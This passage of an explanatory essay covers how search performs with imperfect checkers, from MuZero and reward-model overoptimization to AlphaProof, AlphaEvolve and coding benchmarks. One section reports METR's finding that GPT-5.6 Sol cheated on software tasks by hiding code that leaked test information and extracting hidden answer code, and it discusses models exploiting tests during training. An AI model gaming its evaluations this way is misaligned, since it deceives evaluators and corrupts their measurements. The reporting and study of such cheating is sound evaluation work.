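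A program can limit the effect of a simulator's errors by planning again after every real step. Then the simulator only has to be good enough to pick the next action, and its errors don't carry over from one decision to the next.

### MuZero learns its own model of the game

AlphaZero used the exact rules in three ways when it looked ahead: to work out the position after each move, to rule out illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, consists of three trained parts:

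- The first part turns the recent positions into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any points the move earns.
- The third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value estimate, like AlphaZero's network.

MuZero then runs almost the same tree search as AlphaZero, but steps from one hidden state to the next without using the rules. In training, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, runs its model forward five moves, and adjusts all three parts so that the predicted moves, values and points come closer to what the searches and the game produced. Training doesn't require the hidden state to show where the pieces are, so it can leave out any detail of the board that doesn't help with those predictions.

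MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network for each position. MuZero searched for about a tenth of a second per move in training, but it still matched AlphaZero, which used the real rules, in tests of Go with up to ten seconds per move. If errors in MuZero's learned model had compounded badly, MuZero should have fallen behind as the searches grew longer.

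On 57 Atari video games, longer searches helped much less than in Go. Scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for the Atari games. But searching with the imperfect model still helped training. When they trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that doesn't search, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

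So a program doesn't need the exact rules for look-ahead. But MuZero still needed the real game for training, because every training game relied on it to apply the moves correctly and report the true result. The real game also supplied the legal moves for the current position, though not for the positions MuZero predicted during look-ahead. Training on the board games took a million updates of 2,048 positions each, or about two billion positions counting repeats. For each Atari game, MuZero used 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play, and collected them in 12 hours.

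With that much data, the model could become very accurate for the kinds of positions that occur in play. MuZero also started a new search from the real board before every move.

Like a game-playing program, a robot arm can plan again after every step, but it collects data far more slowly. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a version of MuZero that needed less data because it reused old games, and it still took 200 million frames per Atari game. If it chose an action every four frames, as the standard version did in tests, it made 50 million decisions. An arm that tries one grasp a minute would need 95 years to make as many attempts. Engineers can train the arm in simulation instead, but they then face the reality gap, the loss of performance when it moves to the real world.

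### Choosing the best by a noisy score

A flawed checker causes trouble even when every trial is cheap and exact. In the earlier example of random designs with bell-curve quality, suppose the checker's score is the true quality plus an independent error of the same size, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If $X$ is the quality and $S$ the score, both measured from their averages, then

$$E[X\mid S]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\,S=\frac{S}{2}.$$

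On average, half of a high score comes from noise in the checker. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the best score among 1,000 designs averages $3.24\times\sqrt2=4.58$, and the design with that score has an expected quality of 2.29. A perfect checker would find a design with an expected quality of 3.24 among the same 1,000, and would need only about 55 designs to match the noisy checker's result.

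This is a real loss, but more candidates still help. Rare large errors are worse. Suppose that, besides the ordinary errors, one design in 1,000 has some feature that makes the checker overrate it by 10 points, whatever its quality. The expected quality of the chosen design is then:

| Designs tried | Perfect checker | Ordinary errors | Ordinary errors and a rare large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
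| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

The rare error hardly matters among 10 designs, because probably none of them has the feature. Among 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If one does, it nearly always gets the top score, though it is usually no better than a design picked at random. Among 10,000, about ten designs have the feature, and the program ends up choosing from those ten, so it does about as well as it would have with only ten trials.

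A very high score is still good evidence of quality when the checker makes ordinary errors, but when its errors are rare and large, such a score is mostly evidence that the checker made a mistake. KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones was a rare, large error.

### Over-optimising a learned scoring model

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful answer, no rule can decide which result is better. AI companies therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, and use those comparisons to train a network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model serves as the checker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model searches hard for answers that such a checker scores highly.

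Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges and treated its scores as correct. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one, and trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models and tracked its score from the large one.

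They used two kinds of search. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers with higher scores. To measure how far each method had moved from the original language model, they took the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance between policies that appeared in the analysis of AlphaZero's visit counts. Call this distance $d$. For best-of-$n$,

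$$d^2=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives a distance of 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The true score, counted from the original model's average, followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the search gains at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the checker's errors start to reduce that gain. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model.

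In both cases the true score rises to a peak and then falls, while the small reward model's score keeps climbing. For best-of-$n$, the peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

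Blind sampling moves away from the original model very slowly. If the true score peaked at 1,000 answers, the formula implies that the gain would disappear only at about 50 billion answers. Reinforcement learning reaches the decline more easily because it builds each change on the last one. But when the two methods were compared at the same score from the small reward model, reinforcement learning reached a higher true score at its peak.

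Larger reward models could withstand more search, since $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the reward models a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping early.

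The table of designs helps explain why the true score fell. Gao and colleagues point out that the true score would have kept rising with the measured one if the reward model's errors had followed a bell curve. They think the search instead mostly reached answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

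One large network is an imperfect stand-in for people, who disagree with one another and sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. The experiment leaves out this source of error, so it may understate the problem. Later work suggests that the pattern isn't limited to one training method. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

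More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons limits the benefit of search. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K=d^2$, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

More search helps while $K$ is smaller than $\log M$. Beyond that point, it brings no further gain unless people supply more comparisons. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is about $\log n-1$, so the number of answers worth trying can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A computer can write a million answers overnight, so the supply of human comparisons soon limits the search.

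Aouad and colleagues proved the result for a simple model in which quality follows a bell curve, as in the example of the designs, and tested it with a judge that has 70 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score at each step. By the formula alone, this 500-fold increase should raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted the results very well, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

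### Repeated sampling against imperfect tests

Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A language model can keep writing programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this method has a limit that more computing cannot overcome.

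Let $c$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, and $f$ the chance that a wrong attempt passes the tests anyway. If correct attempts always pass, the first program to pass is correct with probability

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)f}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. With $c=20\%$ and $f=5\%$, the result is 83%, so this model can never match one that gets 90% right on the first try. The argument doesn't apply to formal proofs because a perfect checker has $f=0$ and therefore no ceiling.

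Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. The models sampled programs until one passed the basic tests, and the thorough tests then showed whether it was correct. In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One program turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed, because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false successes. However many programs they sampled, several of them could not reach the score that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, achieved with a single attempt.

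They also found that false successes become more common as attempts go on. This happens even though each attempt is independent of the last, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves half of the problems 60% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, that 5% of its wrong programs pass, and that it stops working on a problem once a program passes. After one attempt per problem, most of the passing programs are for easy problems, and 90% are correct. After up to 100 attempts per problem, nearly every hard problem also has a passing program, and only 57% of the passing programs are correct.

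Whether to continue then depends on how much harm a mistake does. The share of problems solved correctly still rises in this example, from 31% to 57%. But if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that, at the same ratio of harm to benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four real models they examined, even though they counted computing time as free. If mistakes did enough harm, it was best not to try at all.

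The ceiling assumes that the tests stay the same and that each attempt is a fresh guess. But developers can write better tests, and current coding systems read error messages and revise their work. The models in the experiment are also old. Even so, a checker must still be able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a more capable model may find flaws in the tests that a weaker one would miss.

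### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a checker, which their own models were too weak to do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported behaviour close to this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

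METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more of this from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. As a result, it couldn't settle on a figure for the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time:

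| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

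METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this would put the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

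Developers also use automatic tests to train models, and a training run that rewards every passing program would reward these exploits along with the correct solutions. Exploits don't have to be found by luck, as the design with the overrated feature was, because a model that can reason about how the tests work can look for them.

### Games with unstated rules and costly moves

MuZero learned its model from an enormous amount of play. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of the same name, a set of small video games that test whether a system can learn a model from very little play. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, and sometimes can also click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, which combine its rules in harder and harder ways.

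The designers tried to rule out success by blind trial and error. They ran random play for a million steps and required every level after the introductory one to remain unbeaten. Scoring also penalises wasted moves. As *VISTA* (2026) sets out, a completed level earns

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the system took and $h$ is roughly the median number among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. A system that needs twice as many actions as those people gets a quarter of the credit. An unfinished level earns nothing.

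Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. In a game of six levels, a system that completes the first four at the human pace scores 10/21, or 48%. At half that pace it scores 12%. Very efficient play on one level can make up for inefficient play on another, but the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

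The penalty applies only to actions in the game, so a system can reason through any number of imagined trials between moves without penalty. If the claim about search means that a program needs both real trials with little penalty and a simulator supplied to it, AI should do badly here.

At first it did. The tests showed that people could solve every game, while the best AI score in March 2026 was 0.50%. The squared penalty makes that look worse than the action counts might, since a system that finished every level with 14 times the human number of actions would score about the same. But in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results, from runs with different harnesses, meaning the software that connects the model to the game:

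| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it has chosen to carry forward | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when it gets long | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between that 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, still a very large gain. Memory also mattered more than long reasoning. With its reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than on the standard harness with the setting at its maximum.

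According to ARC Prize, Astra worked out the games' mechanics as logical rules and wrote them down in its own shorthand. This helps with compounding error. A network that predicts each step with 99% accuracy will probably make a mistake within 100 steps, but a correct rule, such as "this key moves the block until it hits a wall", stays accurate at every step. A single move with an unexpected result can show that a rule is wrong.

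The result weakens the second part of the claim, that search needs an exact simulator. Astra had to discover the rules itself and did so with few real trials. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. The best score also rose from near zero to near the maximum in six months, which is a reason to be cautious about arguing from current failures.

It weakens the claim as a whole much less. Unlike friction, illness and markets, these games have short rules that a player can learn exactly, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games can also run at 1,000 frames a second or more, so a developer could build thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI did. *ARC-AGI-3* says that its designers believe something similar happened with the two earlier ARC tests, intentionally or not. If so, the fast trials took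 place before the test began, as they did for MuZero.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance in the games depends more on perception than on planning. If so, part of the improvement may have come from seeing the grid better rather than from searching better.

A score near 100% also doesn't make Astra superhuman in the sense used here. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes the result as effectively human parity. The people in the comparison were playing each game for the first time, and nobody has had years to become an expert at these games. More importantly, ARC-AGI-3 still has a perfect checker. The player doesn't know the goal at the start, but the game ends the level as soon as, and only when, the player reaches it.

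## Mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics and programming aren't games, but a computer can often decide whether an answer is right. If search needs only such a check and trials that take little time or money, it should do well in both fields. It has done well in mathematics, where by the autumn of 2026 AI systems had settled problems that had been open for decades. Its record in programming is harder to judge because programs are usually checked with a set of tests, which is less conclusive than a proof checker.

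### What Lean and a test suite check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Take a very simple theorem: for any statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. A proof in Lean consists of commands called tactics, which change the list of what is known and what remains to prove:

1. At the start, the goal is the whole theorem.
2. The first tactic assumes "P and Q", and the goal shrinks to "Q and P".
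3. The second tactic splits this into two goals, Q and P.
4. The assumption supplies both, and no goals remain.

The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a program called the kernel checks that record against the rules of logic. If a faulty tactic builds an invalid record, the kernel rejects it. So Lean is both the simulator, which gives the next state after each tactic, and the checker.

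Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives an example from the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed in the twentieth century. An AI agent settled the problem under two readings of the word "density", but a third reading is still open. Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that were already in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

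Programmers rarely write proofs and mostly rely on tests. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, so a suite of 1,000 tests checks only a tiny fraction of them. A proof covers every input, but only for the property someone specified.

### AlphaProof searches for proofs

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, treats proving a theorem as a game for one player. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how it adapts AlphaZero's method. The state is Lean's list of assumptions and goals, and a move is a tactic. Each tactic costs one point, so the value estimate $V$ is minus the number of tactics still needed. The search turns this into a score between 0 and 1,

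$$Q=\gamma^{-V-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. A tactic that leaves one step to go scores 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, one that leaves eleven would score 0.35. AlphaProof then uses this score in nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero.

A chess position has about 35 possible moves, but a tactic, or proof step in Lean, is a line of text, so the number of possible tactics is unlimited. AlphaProof's network therefore generates a few candidates, and Lean rejects any that don't work. The program generates more candidates at proof states that the search visits often.

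The other difference is that a tactic can split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. AlphaProof values such a state by its hardest goal. If one goal needs 3 more tactics and another needs 10, the value is −10. A split into two goals of 7 tactics each is worth −7, which is better even though the whole proof is one tactic longer. This scoring favors even splits.

AlphaZero has to commit to a move and then search again, but AlphaProof can keep a single search tree for the whole proof attempt and return to any earlier state, because steps can be undone until the proof is finished.

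For training, AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. Every chess game starts from the same position, but mathematics has no such starting point, and people had written relatively few problems in Lean. A language model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each. Many translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the final translator got 60% right. That did little harm in training, since a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The network first studied code, mathematical text and human proofs in Lean, and then learned from its own attempts:

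1. The system picks a statement, preferring new ones and those that AlphaProof solves only sometimes. It decides at random whether to ask for a proof or a disproof.
2. AlphaProof searches until Lean accepts a result or the computing budget runs out. Statements that have defeated it before get a bigger budget.
3. The network trains on the tactics in the successful proofs, and the system throws the failed attempts away.

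This loop took about 80,000 chip-days, and the translations took another 100,000. After training, Hubert and colleagues varied how much computing each new problem received:

| Chip time per problem | Past olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

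The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. For the extra training, a language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof trained on these while it continued to attempt the original.

Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, raised AlphaProof's solve rate on the olympiad problems by about 4 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Going from 12 hours to 500 days, a thousandfold increase, raised it by about 5 points for every tenfold increase. In Braun's chess experiment, each tenfold increase in search added less Elo than the one before. Solve rates and Elo ratings aren't comparable, but AlphaProof's gains held up only because the researchers switched from searching longer to learning about the particular problem.

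At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. This was not superhuman performance. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, much longer than the contestants had. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two later systems that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

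### AlphaEvolve improves a program by trial and error

AlphaProof needs a statement to prove. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, needs a way to score a program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle:

1. A person supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also supplies an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and returns a score.
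2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from its database and shows them, with their scores, to a language model.
3. The language model writes an edit.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can begin with easy tests, so that poor versions drop out early.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

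Removing one multiplication in 49 saves only 2%, but the saving compounds when a computer repeatedly splits a large matrix into blocks. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds of splitting reduce the number of multiplications by $1-(48/49)^6$, or about 12%. The computer also has to add numbers and move them around, so the time saved could be a smaller percentage, or zero.

Nobody has to trust AlphaEvolve to accept this result. The method forms 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. It then adds up multiples of these products to get the answer. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the weights in these three steps, the method is correct exactly when

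$$\sum_{r=1}^{48}u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk}=T_{ijk}\qquad\text{for all } i,j,k=1,\dots,16.$$

Here $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if entry $i$ of the first matrix times entry $j$ of the second belongs in entry $k$ of the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. This gives 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly. The hard part was finding the weights, which AlphaEvolve did indirectly, by improving a program that searches for them. Google DeepMind (2025) shows one set of improvements to that program, made in 15 successive edits.

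Other evaluations are much slower. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 computer-hours evaluating each candidate, though this is a general figure, not the time used for the matrix result. Such long evaluations are feasible because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals from the language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions and needed evaluations of 20 minutes or less. Even so, 1,000 candidates at 100 hours each would occupy one machine for more than 11 years. Many machines can share the work, but slow evaluations still limit AlphaEvolve to a few rounds, like the laboratory with one plate a week.

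Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. They chose problems that a computer can score, and they say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. Designing the score can take a long time even when the trials are fast. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

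AlphaEvolve has an advantage over programs that search for proofs, because its evaluator shows which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, so a long proof with one false step fails just as nonsense does. Formal proof therefore lacks one of the five properties in Wei's "verifier's law", that solutions can be ranked by how good they are. AlphaProof must instead estimate how many steps remain, and its estimate can be wrong.

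### One verdict on a long answer

Language models can also learn from a checker without any search tree. The model writes several answers to a question, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. In a simple version, with question $x$, answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and marks $R_i$ of 1 or 0, training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

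where $\bar R$ is the average mark and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. With a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, this happens 99.2% of the time. A perfect checker is of little use until the model sometimes succeeds, which is one reason why AlphaProof benefits from easier variants of a hard problem.

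Training applies the same weight to every word of an answer. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result, training reinforces the mistake as well as the correction. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Two evenly matched programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 because it made one better move. If it trains on the games it won, that move is the only useful lesson, and Jang counts nearly 30,000 other moves around it. AlphaGo doesn't need to identify which moves won the game, because its tree search gives the network a better target at every move.

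Jang sees two obstacles to using this kind of search for language models. AlphaGo's rule for choosing moves depends on trying the same move many times, but a language model almost never writes the same line of reasoning twice. The value of an unfinished argument is also hard to estimate. He thinks mathematics suits tree search better than a business negotiation does, because one can go back and see which paths looked promising. He regards it as an open question whether this kind of search can work for language models.

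AlphaProof's search separates the tactics that belong to the finished proof from the dead ends, so the network learns only the tactics that worked. But it learns nothing from a search that finds no proof, whereas AlphaZero gets an improved training target for every position, even in a game it loses.

Training on one verdict is inefficient but still works when a company can generate enough answers. Hubert and colleagues cite two language models trained this way, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Their performance improved roughly with the logarithm of the computing used in training and in answering, so each tenfold increase in computing brought a roughly equal gain. This is the same pattern assumed earlier for a year of trials.

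### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

AI companies announced several solutions to open problems in 2026, but announcements leave out the failures, the costs and the human help. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to supply this information. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with 72 hours and $300 of computing.

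The checker is designed to guard against cheating by the model. It checks that the model proved exactly the stated conjecture, without redefining its terms or adding assumptions. It then runs the whole proof through a clean copy of Lean's kernel that the model can't access. The tricks that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using on software tasks would not have helped it much here.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. Four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with bigger budgets and different settings, which brought the total to 5:

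| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. If we keep doubling until the set has $n$ numbers, the largest is $2^{n-1}$. People had found sets with a smaller largest member, about $0.22\times2^n$, but Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

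The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much, and yielded two and a half times as many solutions. The extra attempts weren't a controlled experiment, and some of the money was spent solving the same problems again. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while all 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems failed. A perfect checker will identify any correct solution, but more attempts help only if the model has a reasonable chance of producing one.

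Some of the failures may have been failures to write the proof in Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Tom Adamczewski works, describes an extreme case. An OpenAI model settled a famous conjecture about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the 18-page proof could cite. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but producing one can be a large project.

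Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, but it's unclear whether that is superhuman because no mathematicians took the same test. Even a leading expert given 72 hours for each problem would probably solve none, since all of them had gone unsolved for years despite people's attempts. Astra may therefore already be better than the experts under that time limit. But mathematicians normally choose problems that suit them and work on each one for months or years, and the test didn't measure how Astra would compare with them under those conditions.

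By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. This count isn't comparable with the earlier score, because it includes solutions found without the limit of one attempt and $300. Still, the low score on the fixed budget was a poor guide to how soon the problems would be solved.

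### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. That average excludes the problems that yielded nothing, so the total computing per success was higher.

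Some of the manuscripts had been checked more than others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, or about 156 families if each has one main result. People still need to check whether those Lean statements match the original problems and whether the results are new and important. In the results without a Lean version, the reasoning itself could also be wrong. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

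Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because one argument had a wrong sign and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this counts only errors found quickly, so the true error rate could be much higher. Lean would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign in an essential step.

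Claims about famous problems need particular care. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which approximate answers computers can find efficiently. The article reported at the time of the release that mathematicians had not confirmed such claims and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them.

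Checking by people is now much slower than the search. If a referee needed a week for each manuscript, all 722 would take one person about 14 years, while the model needed the equivalent of hours for each result. Lean can take over part of this work by checking correctness quickly, but it can't explain a proof. Understanding one still takes about as long as a person needs to read and think. Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have yet to digest even the five solutions that passed Lean's check. They add that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, which their test doesn't measure.

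### Passing tests and producing useful software

Coding benchmarks use tests to check answers, and in 2026 OpenAI audited two of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real bugs in existing software, and tests determine whether the fix works. In February, OpenAI reported on 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

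Besides letting wrong programs through, tests can reject correct ones. A good programmer could then fail with a working solution, while a model that remembered the original fix could pass by reproducing its details. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A very high score could therefore reflect memory as well as skill, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

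A program can also pass every test and still be useless. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that when programmers used AI tools, their coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

One explanation is that much of the additional code was poor, and that tests didn't reveal it. This would fit the claim that search does less well with a weak checker. But the same figures could arise if all the code were excellent. Writing code is only part of making a release. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes and deal with users. If writing code takes a share $c$ of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

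$$\frac{1}{1-c+c/2.8}.$$

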